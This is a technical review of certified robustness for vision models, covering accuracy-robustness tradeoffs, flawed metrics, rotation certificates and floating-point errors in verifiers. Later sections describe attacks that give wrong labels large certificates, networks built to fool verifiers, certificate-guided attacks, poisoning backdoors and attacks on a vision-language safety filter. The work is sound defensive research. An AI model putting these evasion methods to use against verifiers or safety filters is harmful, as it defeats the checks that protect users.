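Certified classifiers usually lose clean accuracy when trained for a larger radius. LipNeXt, for example, loses 16 points of clean accuracy on ImageNet when trained for a radius of 1 instead of 36/255. This loss can have three causes. The data may prevent any classifier from being both accurate and robust, which is the only cause that can't be avoided. The model may be unable to represent a better classifier, or training may fail to find it. Or the proof may be too loose, so that training has to give up accuracy to make the proof work.

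### Data that force a choice

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, constructed a dataset on which no classifier can be both very accurate and robust. Each example has a label of +1 or −1, one strong feature and d weak features. The strong feature equals the label 95% of the time and its opposite otherwise. Each weak feature equals the label times a small number η, plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1.

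With d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, a single weak feature has the right sign only 51.2% of the time. Averaging all 10,000 features reduces the standard deviation of the noise to 0.01. The expected average is therefore three standard deviations on the correct side of zero, and the average has the right sign 99.9% of the time.

An attacker who shifts every weak feature by 0.06 towards the wrong class moves the average from 0.03 to −0.03 and reduces this classifier's accuracy to 0.1%. The same attack cannot reverse the strong feature, which is always 1 or −1. A classifier that uses only the strong feature therefore has 95% accuracy with or without the attack, which is 4.9 points lower than the other classifier's clean accuracy.

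Combining the features differently does not avoid the problem. After the attack, an example with label +1 and a correct strong feature looks exactly like an unaltered example with label −1 and an incorrect strong feature, so a classifier cannot treat the two differently. The first kind makes up 95% of the attacked examples with its label, and the second only 5% of the unaltered examples with its label. Each point of clean accuracy given up therefore gains at most 19 points of robust accuracy. In general, a classifier with a clean accuracy of 1 − δ has a robust accuracy of at most

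δ · p/(1 − p),

where p is the reliability of the strong feature. With p = 0.95, a clean accuracy of 99% limits robust accuracy to 19%, and a clean accuracy of 96% limits it to 76%. More training data would not help, because the limit comes from the distribution itself.

Experiments on real images partly fit this account. Tsipras and colleagues found that an ordinary linear classifier for MNIST gave weight even to weakly informative pixels, while a robust one did not. Adversarial training improved clean accuracy with few training images, especially on MNIST, but lowered it on the full training sets.

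### Are real image classes far apart?

In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) measured the ℓ∞ distance between the closest images with different labels. The table leaves out a few duplicates and very noisy images. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers, and Restricted ImageNet uses a subset of the ImageNet classes.

| ℓ∞ distance | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | SVHN | Restricted ImageNet |
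|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual radius | 0.1 | 0.031 | 0.031 | 0.005 |
| Closest pair within the training set | 0.737 | 0.212 | 0.094 | 0.180 |
| Closest pair of a test and a training image | 0.812 | 0.220 | 0.110 | 0.224 |

Every distance between images of different classes is more than twice the usual radius, so the permitted regions around them do not overlap. Yang and colleagues prove that if all possible images of different classes are at least 2r apart, some classifier is perfectly accurate and robust up to radius r. It assigns an input to the class of the nearest possible image, so every possible image is in effect a prototype. An unaltered image is at distance a = 0 from its own class and at distance b ≥ 2r from any other, so the nearest-prototype certificate, (b − a)/2, is at least r.

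Nobody has such a complete set of prototypes. With only the training images, the same rule becomes ordinary nearest-neighbour classification, which works poorly on photographs. According to *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024), a robust classifier may exist but not be learnable from data, even when an accurate one is.

Yang and colleagues nevertheless conclude that current training methods cause the loss of accuracy. The most robust networks they tested did much better on training images than on test images. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, narrowed this gap and improved test accuracy with and without attacks.

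The distances Yang and colleagues measured do not rule out the explanation of Tsipras and colleagues because, as Yang and colleagues acknowledge, they come from a sample of images and not the whole distribution. The classes in the artificial dataset overlap completely, since the noise can produce any weak-feature values under either label, but the same measurement would make them seem widely separated. Among 50,000 examples, the closest pair with different labels would typically differ by more than 4 in at least one of the 10,000 weak features, about 70 times the attacker's shift.

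### Limits from ambiguous labels

Some images are ambiguous even before an attack. *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors* (Zhang and Sun, 2024) gives the example of a photograph that seems to show a cat but could be a dog seen from behind. The Bayes error is the lowest error rate any classifier could achieve given such ambiguity.

A robust classifier has to give an image's neighbours the same label as the image. Zhang and Sun model this by spreading each label evenly over the neighbourhood, which blurs the classes into one another. They prove that this blurring never lowers the Bayes error. They calculate a limit on certified accuracy from the blurred classes, counting every input near the boundary as impossible to certify.

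Zhang and Sun tested the calculation on Moons, an artificial two-dimensional dataset with a known distribution. Blurring with an ℓ∞ radius of 0.15 raised the Bayes error from 8.5% to 9.2%, and the calculated limit on certified accuracy was 85.7%. A network with certified training reached 84.2%. For CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the calculated limit is 67.49%, and the best certified accuracy they cite is 62.84%. AD-CERT has since reached 65.1%.

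The CIFAR-10 limit is much less certain than the Moons limit because Zhang and Sun had to estimate how images are distributed in 3,072 dimensions from a few thousand examples per class. Their method spreads a little probability around each example, so the estimated overlap between classes depends heavily on how widely it is spread.

The formula also doesn't limit every possible classifier. Suppose the inputs are spread evenly along a line and two classes alternate in stripes 1.5ε wide. Every input is within ε of a boundary, so the formula gives a limit of 0%. But a classifier that always predicts the same class is correct and perfectly robust for half the inputs. The formula assumes that the boundary follows the blurred classes, while a better robust classifier might ignore some of the stripes.

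Results under attack also cast doubt on the 67.49% limit for CIFAR-10. One of De Palma's adversarially trained networks kept 73.3% accuracy under attack at 2/255. If the limit were correct, about 6% of the test images would have adversarial examples that a standard suite of attacks had missed.

In reply to the argument from separation, Zhang and Sun say that photography and compression lose information, so some ambiguity is inevitable. They point out that human annotators disagreed about more than a third of CIFAR-10 images. This disagreement shows that labels are uncertain, but the estimated Bayes error for CIFAR-10 is at most about 5%. Most of the calculated 32.5% loss therefore comes from the blurring rather than ambiguity in the original images.

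The dispute depends on whether the classes overlap in the full distribution, and no finite set of photographs is enough to tell. People usually still recognise an image after a small change, which suggests that an accurate and robust classifier exists. Tsipras and colleagues respond that networks outperform people on some benchmarks, perhaps by using fragile features that people ignore. A robust network would have to give up those features and the accuracy they provide.

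### Telling a weak model from a loose proof

The gap between accuracy under attack and certified accuracy may come from a weak attack or a loose proof. Researchers can test whether the proof is loose by keeping the trained network fixed and changing only the verifier. For example, an exact calculation nearly doubled the certified accuracy of the GLVQ prototype classifier. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) notes that using the runner-up class's vote share can also enlarge the certified radius in randomized smoothing, especially with strong noise.

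This test misses some of the lost accuracy when a network was trained to suit its proof. The final certificate may be almost exact only because training avoided accurate networks that could not be certified with that proof method. Measuring this loss requires training the same architecture on the same data with and without the proof. De Palma's CIFAR-10 networks come close to this comparison. At a radius of 8/255, the adversarially trained network's clean accuracy is 23 points higher than the certified network's, and it is also more accurate under attack. The same architecture can represent both networks, so neither its capacity nor the data explains the difference.

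To test how the network affects certified accuracy, researchers can keep the data and proof method fixed and vary the network's size or training. Widening LipNeXt improved its certified accuracy, so the smaller versions had not reached a limit set by the data. If accuracy is high on the training set but low on the test set, the network is generalising badly. If it is low on both, either the network cannot fit the data or training has failed.

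Pfrommer, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Asymmetric Certified Robustness via Feature-Convex Neural Networks*, give an unusually clear example of training failing to find weights that fit the data. They use input-convex networks, whose score is a convex function of the input, meaning its graph curves upwards like a bowl. They show that a network of this kind can correctly classify every CIFAR-10 training image of a cat or a dog, but the one they trained reached only 73.4% accuracy on those images.

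Smoothing can also lose accuracy when the classes are perfectly separated. *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing* (2020) shows that strong noise makes narrow decision regions shrink and eventually vanish. Suppose class A occupies an interval of width 2 and class B everything outside it. With σ = 1.5, even at the centre of the interval only 49.5% of noisy samples fall in A, so the smoothed classifier never predicts A.

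Testing whether the data themselves limit accuracy is hardest. Researchers can use artificial data with a known limit, as Zhang and Sun did with the Moons dataset. For photographs, they can show people the altered images that fool a network. If people also change their answers, the attack has altered the content and the error may be unavoidable. If people still recognise the original class, the data probably do not force the error.

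### How an average radius hides the cost

Researchers often summarise a smoothed classifier by its average certified radius, counting misclassified images as zero. Take two images and σ = 1, with 100,000 votes each:

| Classifier | Radius, image 1 | Radius, image 2 | Average radius | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct class gets 90% of the votes on both images | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 100% |
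| Unanimously correct on image 1, always wrong on image 2 | 3.8 | 0 | 1.9 | 50% |

The second classifier has the higher average, although it misclassifies half the images. It could even output the class of image 1 for every input.

*Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2024) attributes this to how steeply the radius rises as the votes approach unanimity. Increasing the correct class's share of the votes from 99% to 99.9% adds about 0.76σ to the radius, while increasing it from 0% to 49% adds nothing. The paper also shows that the ranking of classifiers by average certified radius can depend on the number of votes. In a balanced two-class dataset, a constant classifier beats one that gives the correct class 90% of the votes on every image with 50 votes, loses with 100 and wins again with 200.

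The problem affects published comparisons. Of ten papers from 2020 to 2024 that changed the base model and claimed the best results, seven based the claim on the average radius alone and did not improve results at every radius.

Sun and colleagues then trained networks to exploit the metric. Partway through training on noisy images, they discarded the images on which the network did badly under noise. They used the easiest of the remaining images more often and adjusted the noise to make the network fail. The following CIFAR-10 results are for σ = 0.5. CAT-RS is the earlier method with the highest average radius.

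| Training | Average radius | Certified (%) at 0 | At 0.25 | At 0.5 | At 1.0 | At 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary noise | 0.562 | 68.7 | 57.6 | 45.7 | 23.7 | 9.4 |
| CAT-RS | 0.757 | 62.3 | 56.8 | 50.5 | 38.5 | 27.1 |
| Focus on easy images | 0.760 | 59.3 | 54.8 | 49.6 | 38.9 | 29.0 |

The new method has the highest average radius, but its certified accuracy at radius 0 is 9.4 percentage points lower than that of ordinary noise training. On ImageNet, it achieved 85% to 97% of the best earlier methods' improvement in average radius.

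Adjusting the noise alone reduced the share at radius 0 to 63.4%. Discarding the hard images alone left it almost unchanged, at 68.4%, so discarding them was not the main reason for the loss of accuracy. Sun and colleagues accept that the larger radii are real improvements for anyone who needs them, but they recommend reporting either the best certified accuracy at each radius or the full distribution of vote shares, so that readers can see which images a method does worse on.

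### Certifying only one class

A guarantee can reduce clean accuracy less if it covers fewer cases. Pfrommer and colleagues consider settings where attackers benefit from only one kind of misclassification. For example, someone who writes a malicious program wants a detector to classify it as harmless, but has no reason to make harmless programs look malicious. Only the "malicious" class, which the researchers call the sensitive class, then needs a certificate.

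In their design, a simple feature map φ processes the input, a convex network g computes a score, and a positive score means the sensitive class. The certified radius is

R = g(φ(x)) / (Lip(φ) · ‖∇g(φ(x))‖*),

where Lip(φ) is the feature map's Lipschitz constant and ‖·‖* measures the gradient for the chosen threat model, in the same way as the weights of a linear classifier. The radius is therefore the classifier's confidence divided by its sensitivity.

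In an ordinary network, this calculation is unsafe because the slope may become steeper away from the input. A convex function never falls below its tangent, so the slope at the input is enough. Suppose the score is x² − 1. At x = 3, the score is 8 and the slope is 6, which gives a radius of 8/6 ≈ 1.33. The boundary is at x = 1, so the certified radius is valid but smaller than the true distance of 2.

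The argument fails for the other class because a convex score can get steeper towards the boundary. At x = 0.9, the score is −0.19 and the slope is 1.8. Dividing the score's magnitude by the slope gives 0.106, but the boundary is only 0.1 away. Pfrommer and colleagues therefore give up any guarantee against attacks that cause false alarms. Their main design also handles only two classes.

Shifting the threshold can improve the guarantee for the sensitive class while making the classifier do worse on the other class. Adding 0.5 to every score in the example increases the radius at x = 3 to 1.42 but narrows the harmless region, moving its edges from ±1 to ±0.71. In the extreme, the classifier labels everything malicious and has an infinite radius. Pfrommer and colleagues avoid this in their comparisons by choosing thresholds that give both classes the same clean accuracy.

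On CIFAR-10 cats and dogs, their network has a clean accuracy of 68.0%, compared with 76.1% for the Cayley network. Its ℓ1 certificates match or beat those of the other methods, while its ℓ2 and ℓ∞ certificates are comparable but not the best. Each certificate takes about two milliseconds, compared with almost six seconds for smoothing.

For malware, an ℓ1 radius of r covers arbitrary changes to r bytes of the file. Pfrommer and colleagues acknowledge that this has limited practical value, because reordering unrelated instructions can change many bytes without changing what the program does.

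Without a feature map, the gradient that determines the radius is also the saliency map, as in a linear classifier. It shows which inputs the score is most sensitive to, and these limit the certificate. The feature map used for cats and dogs gives each pixel value two coefficients, one for its difference from the dataset's average and one for the size of that difference. The resulting saliency map is faithful to the certificate but may be hard for people to read.

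### Guarantees that hold on average

*Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) keeps all the classes but weakens the guarantee for individual images. A prediction is approved if it passes a test that takes little compute, called the proxy. The guarantee limits how often an attacker can change a prediction and still get it approved. In the main experiments, this happens at most 5% of the time, averaged over randomly arriving images.

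The system first chooses a label by majority vote over 50 noisy copies of the image. The proxy then runs the network on one more noisy copy and approves the label if its score exceeds a threshold. To set the threshold, Zargarbashi and colleagues run the full smoothing certificate on 200 to 500 unlabelled images. The proxy cannot falsely approve an image that passes, because no permitted change alters its prediction. They choose the lowest threshold at which the proxy approves the remaining images rarely enough.

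An attacker can also make approval more likely, so the threshold must allow for this. The smoothing theorem limits how much the approval rate can rise within the radius. For σ = 0.5, the 5% allowance shrinks on unaltered images to 2.7% at a radius of 0.14, 0.4% at 0.5 and 0.08% at 0.75. *RRISE* also gives an average guarantee, but its prediction network has no such protection against altered images.

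The method adds one imaginary failure to the count as a safety margin. With 500 images this already amounts to 0.2%, so no useful threshold exists at radius 0.75. The results for a ResNet-50 on ImageNet reflect this:

| ℓ2 radius | Certified accuracy with full voting (%) | Certified accuracy with the proxy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.14 | 56.1 | 48.5 |
| 0.25 | 53.6 | 41.7 |
| 0.5 | 47.6 | 28.0 |
| 0.75 | 41.1 | none |

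The proxy system needs 51 forward passes per image instead of 2,000. It can also run the full certificate on rejected images, which recovers the lost certificates but takes 829 passes on average at radius 0.14. A version with much heavier sampling during calibration can certify some images at radius 0.75.

The guarantee does not protect any particular image, class or group. If 1% of images show a rare animal, the system could falsely approve every attack on those images and still stay within the 5% limit. That limit is a share of all images, not just approved ones. At radius 0.5, the proxy approves about 29% of images, so up to 17% of the approvals could be false if the approval rate stayed the same.

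The guarantee covers attackers who can choose how to change an image but not which images the system receives, so it does not cover someone who searches for photographs on which the proxy fails and submits only those. It also does not hold if the kind of images the system receives changes, unless its operators recalibrate the proxy. Zargarbashi and colleagues suggest uses where occasional errors are acceptable, such as auditing large datasets.

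Another weaker guarantee is probabilistic robustness, which requires the answer to stay the same for most changes within the radius, not all. *How Does Bayes Error Limit Probabilistic Robust Accuracy* (2024) finds that the limit ambiguous labels place on accuracy then corresponds to a much smaller neighbourhood. However, a determined attacker can search for the changes that alter the answer.

### Does interpretability cost more?

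An interpretable design restricts which classifiers a model can represent, so the best interpretable robust classifier cannot be more accurate than the best robust classifier of any kind. But trained networks are usually far from the best possible, so the restriction may not reduce accuracy in practice and may even improve it.

Robustness can also make a classifier easier to explain, and not only by making its gradients more readable. In the dataset of Tsipras and colleagues, the robust classifier uses one feature while the more accurate one combines 10,000, so the robust classifier is less accurate but simpler to explain.

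Measuring how much interpretability itself reduces performance requires two certified models that differ only in the interpretable part. Zhang and colleagues came close by comparing a concept bottleneck with an ordinary network, both built on ResNet-50. On generated bird images, the smoothed bottleneck kept its original prediction slightly less often than the ordinary network. However, the test measured robustness to changes in latent codes, and the difference disappeared on RIVAL-10.

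For patches, the PatchCURE transformer with an additive evidence map was clearly less accurate than PatchCleanser's most robust setting. This comparison overstates how much accuracy the map loses, because PatchCURE also restricts attention to small groups of tiles and runs about 75 times as fast. By contrast, prototypes on MNIST had higher clean and certified accuracy than the Lipschitz-bounded GloRob network, but the two models differ in almost every other way.

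A cleaner experiment would train two versions of a length-preserving network on the same images for the same radius, one ending in prototypes and the other in an ordinary linear layer. Both would have valid pixel certificates, so any consistent difference in clean or certified accuracy could be attributed to the prototypes. Repeating the training several times would show whether the difference was larger than chance alone would produce.

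## What certificates for vision models leave unprotected

A larger certified radius does not protect a classifier against every attack. An attacker can change the input in a way the threat model doesn't cover, exploit an error in the computed radius, or tamper with the training data. Better proofs can fix only some of these failures.

### Changes that a norm does not describe

Adding 0.05 to every value of a 224 × 224 colour photograph, on a scale of 0 to 1, makes it slightly brighter. The change has an ℓ2 norm of 0.05 × √150,528, or about 19, and an ℓ∞ norm of almost 13/255, so the usual norm certificates do not cover it. Small rotations, shifts of a few pixels and new surface textures can also change many pixels by large amounts while the object stays the same. Enlarging the certified radius is not a sensible remedy, because an ℓ2 radius of 19 would also let an attacker turn about 120 pixels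 from black to white, which is enough to erase a small object.

Changes such as rotation need their own certificates. Fischer, Baader and Vechev (2020), in *Certified Defense to Image Transformations via Randomized Smoothing*, add random noise to the rotation angle instead of the pixels. The system takes a vote over the rotated copies, and the smoothing theorem gives a certified radius in degrees. If the angles have a standard deviation of 30° and the winning class has 90% of the votes, the radius is 38°.

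The theorem requires that turning a picture by 10° and then by 5° gives exactly the same result as turning it by 15°. The results differ on a grid of pixels because each turn computes new pixel values by averaging neighbouring ones. The same happens when a row of pixels moves sideways. Shifting the row 0, 1, 0, 0 to the right by half a pixel gives 0, 0.5, 0.5, 0, and a second half-pixel shift gives 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.25, whereas a single shift by a whole pixel gives 0, 0, 1, 0.

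Fischer and colleagues therefore estimate how large this interpolation error can be in the ℓ2 norm and smooth each rotated copy a second time, with ordinary pixel noise. A copy's vote counts only if its pixel certificate is larger than the error. They use an error limit of 0.55 for MNIST and 1.20 for ImageNet, so rotation certificates for photographs depend on fairly large pixel certificates.

In the following results, the attacker may rotate an image by up to 30° in either direction. The last two columns describe the spread of the certified angles.

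| Dataset | Accuracy of the base network (%) | Correct and certified for some angle (%) | A quarter of angles are below | Median angle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99 | 97 | 38° | 45° |
| CIFAR-10 | 72 | 56 | 7° | 25° |
| Restricted ImageNet | 84 | 73 | 12° | 30° |
| ImageNet | 32 | 23 | 2° | 16° |

Fischer and colleagues report a provable accuracy of 73% on Restricted ImageNet for rotations of up to 30°, but a quarter of the certified angles are about 12° or less. The guarantees in the two ImageNet rows also formally cover only random rotations, not rotations chosen by an attacker. Finding the worst interpolation error over all angles was too slow for large images, so the researchers used the largest error among ten random angles.

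A deployed system also has to handle images that somebody has already altered. If the attacker's pixel changes are smaller than r and the received image has a certified radius of at least r, the original lies inside the certified region and has the same label. This argument fails for rotations because rotating the received image back does not restore the original. Fischer and colleagues' strictest method computes the range of values each original pixel could have had and bounds the interpolation error for all those possible originals. On MNIST digits that an attack had rotated by up to 10°, it classified 98% correctly and certified 76% of these, taking about 46 seconds per image.

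Better proofs can extend protection to changes that a few numbers describe, such as an angle or a distance. Combinations of rotations and shifts are harder to certify, because they do not combine by simple addition as the angles of successive rotations do. New textures are also harder, because no short list of parameters describes them. Explanations may help researchers decide which changes to certify. BagNet's evidence maps showed that it recognised a fish by the fingers holding it, so researchers could test what happens when the fingers change. But a map of the unaltered image does not show how the network will respond to a rotation.

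### Large certificates for wrong labels

In *Breaking certified defenses*, Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein (2020) altered images so that certified classifiers gave them a wrong label and a large certificate. The changes are smooth and mostly affect brightness, so they are hard to notice even though they are large in the ℓ2 norm. In one example, a smoothed ImageNet classifier labels a black swan as a hook.

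An attack can alter an image so that it gets a different label and still has a valid certificate. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the certificate only guarantees that the label stays the same within the certified radius of the image the classifier received. The original image can have a valid certificate too, but the two certified regions can't overlap, since their labels differ. If the original has a radius of 0.47 and the altered image has a radius of 0.65, the two images must be at least 1.12 apart, and the attack can make larger changes than that.

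On CIFAR-10, the altered images had larger average radii than natural ones at all four noise levels, for example 0.65 compared with 0.47 at σ = 0.5. On ImageNet, they had larger radii only at the lowest noise level, where the averages were 0.31 and 0.30, although Ghiasi and colleagues write that the pattern holds across their models. At σ = 1, the altered images averaged 0.64 and the natural ones 1.04. The researchers tried only ten target classes for ImageNet, so a full search might find larger certificates. A small radius could be a weak warning sign on ImageNet, but the radii of natural and altered images overlap too much for a reliable test.

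A tighter proof would not help, because it would also enlarge the certificate for the wrong label. The classifier would need to be more accurate on such images, or the threat model would need to include smooth changes in brightness.

A person who sees the swan next to the label "hook" can notice the mistake without an explanation. In an automatic system, a prototype classifier could store the hook that scored as most similar, and an auditor could later find the mismatch. It is uncertain whether this would work against a deliberate attack. An attacker who can control the label and the certificate may also be able to control the explanation, as the attacks on saliency maps suggest.

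### Errors in the computed radius

The proofs behind certificates assume exact real numbers, but computers round numbers to a limited number of digits. For example, the score x₁ + x₂ − 5 is 2.5 at the point (4, 3.5), so the distance to the boundary is 2.5/√2, or about 1.7678. A computer that kept three digits would report a radius of 1.77, but a change of length 1.769, which is within that radius, could alter the answer.

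Computers store numbers to about 7 or 16 significant digits, but Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022), in *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, found that an attacker can still exploit the rounding errors. They searched for altered images just inside the reported radius that changed the classifier's answer. Computing the length of a change also involves rounding, so they used a weaker test, which requires only the computed length to be within the radius, and a stricter one, which requires the true length to be. If the certificate were sound, the attack's success rate would be zero, apart from the small failure probability that smoothing allows.

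| Classifier | Success by computed length (%) | Success by true length (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Random linear classifiers | about 50 | about 5 |
| Linear classifiers for pairs of MNIST digits | up to 23.2 | up to 0.16 |
| Small MNIST network with a complete verifier | 15.8 | not tested |
| Smoothed MNIST network | up to 21.1 | not tested |

The much lower rates in the stricter test suggest that many of the violations come from rounding errors in the length of the change, not in the radius. The practical danger for a fixed network is also limited, since an attacker who can make a change almost as long as the radius can usually make a slightly longer one. The errors matter more when someone else supplies the network. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, constructed networks for which CROWN gives wrong results. A supplier could use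 this method to pass off a fragile network as verified.

Jia and Rinard also compared five ways of computing the same convolution in PyTorch. The results differed slightly, so each version had its own adversarial examples that a complete verifier had ruled out. A proof therefore has to match the software and hardware the network will run on.

Subtracting a small safety allowance from every radius is not enough, because Jin and colleagues constructed a linear classifier with extreme weights and inputs for which the radius was wrong by as much as about 1,000. The sound remedy is to replace each number with an interval that must contain the exact value, rounding the lower end down and the upper end up. In the three-digit example, the interval for the radius would run from 1.76 to 1.77, and the system would report 1.76. When Jin and colleagues did this for their random linear classifiers, the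 attack's success rate fell to zero in both tests.

Sound arithmetic has a greater drawback for deep networks. Every operation must use intervals, which widen from layer to layer as in bound propagation, so some valid certificates are lost. Jia and Rinard reported in 2020 that optimisation solvers with exact or cautious arithmetic performed poorly and that nobody had applied them to neural networks. Some incomplete methods already allowed for rounding, at least for simple implementations. Another option is a quantised network, which avoids floating-point numbers.

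Underestimating the Lipschitz constant L, like rounding, can make a certified radius unsound. A Lipschitz certificate divides by L, and many programs estimate L with the power method, which repeatedly multiplies a vector by the weight matrix to find the direction that the matrix stretches most. Brau and colleagues point out that this estimate approaches the true value from below. For example, a matrix that stretches one direction by 3 and a perpendicular one by 2 stretches the diagonal between them by only 2.55. If the program stopped at 2.55, the certified radius would be 18% too large. A newer method, Gram iteration, approaches the true value from above, so stopping early is safe.

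Brau and colleagues also describe work by Tobler and colleagues, who wrote a certifier and proved it correct. In the process, they found exploitable errors in the published code for GloRo, a Lipschitz-bounded design. In one demonstration, the code certified 98.42% of the MNIST test images at an ℓ2 radius of 1.58, but attacks found adversarial examples within that radius for more images than the code had left uncertified, so some of the certified images were vulnerable.

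Better proofs and better code can fix all these errors, but explanations are unlikely to reveal them. Two images on either side of a rounding error look identical, and in a linear classifier they also have the same gradient. Finding the error requires recomputing the radius with sound arithmetic.

### What a published certificate reveals

A certificate marks a region that contains no adversarial examples, so an attacker who can read it can skip that region when searching. *Et Tu Certifications* (2023) reports that an attack with access to certificates found the smallest adversarial examples 74% more often than comparable attacks, and that its median perturbation was more than 10% smaller. The guarantee still holds, since these examples lie outside the certified region. A tighter proof would make the problem worse by describing the safe region more exactly.

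Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, recommend that only people with trusted access to a model should see its certificates. This helps against outsiders who can only submit images. But under the usual threat model, the attacker already has the network's weights, and anyone with the weights of a Lipschitz-bounded network can compute its certificates.

Explanations can disclose even more. For a linear classifier or a perfectly trained two-class optimal-transport network, an attacker can compute the nearest adversarial example from the radius and the gradient. The closer a model comes to deriving its explanation and certificate from the same function, the more publishing both may help an attacker.

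Cullen and colleagues argue that certified robustness does not yet amount to security. For a deployed model, the certified radius is only a bound on the distance to the nearest image that the model would classify differently. Researchers often describe it as a bound on the distance to the nearest adversarial example, which assumes that the received image is unaltered and its label correct. An altered image can also have a certificate, so Cullen and colleagues conclude that only a missing certificate is a reliable warning.

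If an attacker cannot make changes larger than r, a certificate of at least r on the received image proves that no such attack changed the answer. Cullen and colleagues accept this guarantee but doubt that real attackers will respect the limit. Their stronger claim is that the word "guarantee" will make users complacent and lead them to neglect other protection. They support this prediction mainly by analogy with privacy guarantees, which companies can use as advertising.

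An earlier paper, *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (2023), argues that norm certificates should be a minimum requirement for security-critical uses. A model that fails under tiny pixel changes is unlikely to be safe against larger ones, and a proof ends the cycle in which every new defence is broken by a new attack. The two positions are compatible if users treat a certificate as one necessary check among several. Cullen and colleagues themselves suggest combining certificates with other screening. They also ask researchers to explain what a radius means for a given dataset, since a radius of 2 may contain many ordinary images in one dataset and none in another.

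### Detection, segmentation and vision-language models

Most certificates cover a single label for a whole image, but many vision systems produce other outputs. A segmentation model labels every pixel, so a 224 × 224 image has 50,176 labels. If each label had a smoothing certificate with a 0.1% chance of error, about 50 certificates could be wrong at once. Keeping the total chance of error at 0.1% reduces the largest possible radius only slightly, from 3.8σ to 3.6σ with 100,000 unanimous votes. Object edges are likely to be a harder problem, because noise divides the votes there. Lipschitz bounds are an alternative to smoothing, and Brau and colleagues cite recent work that applies them to medical image segmentation.

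An object detector draws boxes around the objects it finds, so a certificate has to cover the position of each box as well as its label. A certificate for the label alone would not rule out an attack that makes a pedestrian's box disappear. The smoothing theorem extends to a single box coordinate if the system reports the median over noisy copies of the image. With σ = 0.5, a change of length 0.25 can move this median no further than the 31st or 69th percentile of the original values. But noise can also make boxes appear or vanish, and the system has to work out which boxes in different copies belong to the same object.

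Vision-language models take both an image and text, and an attacker may change both. In *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing*, Delattre, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain why separate certificates for the two inputs do not guarantee robustness when both change. Suppose that a safety filter classifies 90% of noisy copies as unsafe, and that the worst permitted change to either the text or the image alone could lower this to 60%. Either change alone leaves a majority for "unsafe", but both together may not.

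The hybrid method adds Gaussian noise to the image and randomly replaces some of the text's tokens (words or parts of words). It then finds the worst base classifier for both kinds of noise at once, using the same reasoning as for images alone. The guarantee covers up to d changed tokens together with an image change of up to a stated ℓ2 length.

Delattre and colleagues tested the method on LLaVA-Guard, a vision-language model that classifies content as safe or unsafe. They used 400 memes that LLaVA-Guard classifies as unsafe only when the text and picture appear together. The attacker could add tokens to the end of the text. With σ = 0.5, the method certified 38% of the memes against three added tokens and an image change of length 0.5, but almost none against five or more added tokens. When the attacker could replace any token, the average number of replacements certified was 0.33, compared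 with 1.02 for a method that protects the text alone.

The average image radius was 3.76 with one added token, but this can't be compared directly with the radii of ordinary smoothed classifiers. The average covers only the 100 examples on which at least one of the methods gave a useful certificate. In addition, the filter reports "unsafe" if more than about one noisy copy in 22,000 is unsafe, whereas ordinary smoothing requires a majority. With σ = 1 and half the copies unsafe, the filter's rule gives an image-only radius of 3.9, while a majority vote gives zero. The low threshold makes unsafe content hard to hide but false alarms more likely, and the certificate doesn't cover content that the filter considers safe.

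The certificate covers a yes-or-no decision, not the free-form text that most vision-language models produce. Computing it took about 500 seconds per example on an H100 graphics card, compared with 156 seconds for the image alone. A faster version took 44 seconds but gave smaller guarantees.

Developers of the leading commercial models generally do not publish parameter counts, so their sizes are hard to compare directly with those of certified models. Smoothing works on models of any size but needs many runs per input. LipNeXt needs only one run. It has two billion parameters, far more than the image classifiers in VNN-COMP's regular track, but it has no attention. Vision-language models are usually built on transformers, and Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks. Better proofs could narrow this gap, particularly for attention.

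An additive explanation might not reveal what makes a meme unsafe. Suppose a filter gives the text alone a score of 0, the picture alone 0 and the two together 1. SHAP would give the text and the picture half the credit each. It would do the same if each scored 0.5 alone and the two together still scored 1, so the explanation does not show that only the combination is unsafe.

### Poisoned training data

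All the certificates so far take the trained network as given. If an attacker has altered the training data, which is called poisoning, the certificates are still valid, but they apply to a network that the attacker helped to shape. For example, the network may give an answer the attacker chose whenever a certain mark appears in the image.

*FullCert* (Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz, 2024) certifies training and prediction together by applying interval bounds to the whole process. It starts with a range for every pixel of every training image and computes a range for each gradient and weight. The resulting weight ranges contain every network the attacker could have produced. An image receives a certificate if all networks within these ranges classify it correctly, even after a small change to the image itself.

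The ranges can only widen during training. If a weight lies within 1 ± 0.1, its gradient lies within 2 ± 0.5, and the training step is 0.1 times the gradient, then the new weight lies within 0.8 ± 0.15. The range widens even if every possible network is moving towards the same best value, because intervals do not record which weight belongs with which gradient. Training starts to diverge once the range of the weights includes the best value, so long training runs give useless bounds.

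Lorenz and colleagues tested FullCert on two small two-class problems. On Two-Moons, a dataset of points in the plane, training from scratch gave a certified accuracy of 75% for changes of up to 0.001. On MNIST images of the digits 1 and 7, where guessing would be right about half the time, it gave 60% for changes of up to 0.0001. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a change of 0.0001 is about a fortieth of the smallest step in an 8-bit image, so the certificate covers no actual change to an ordinary image file. Certified accuracy was higher when training started from a network trained on 100 trusted images. FullCert's bounds also do not account for rounding, because it uses PyTorch's ordinary arithmetic, although Lorenz and colleagues expect the effect to be negligible.

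Other methods cover attackers who alter only a few features or labels. BagFlip, for example, trains 1,000 models on random parts of the data and takes a vote, which gives a probabilistic guarantee. Lorenz and colleagues found that neither BagFlip nor FullCert gives useful protection against the changes the other covers.

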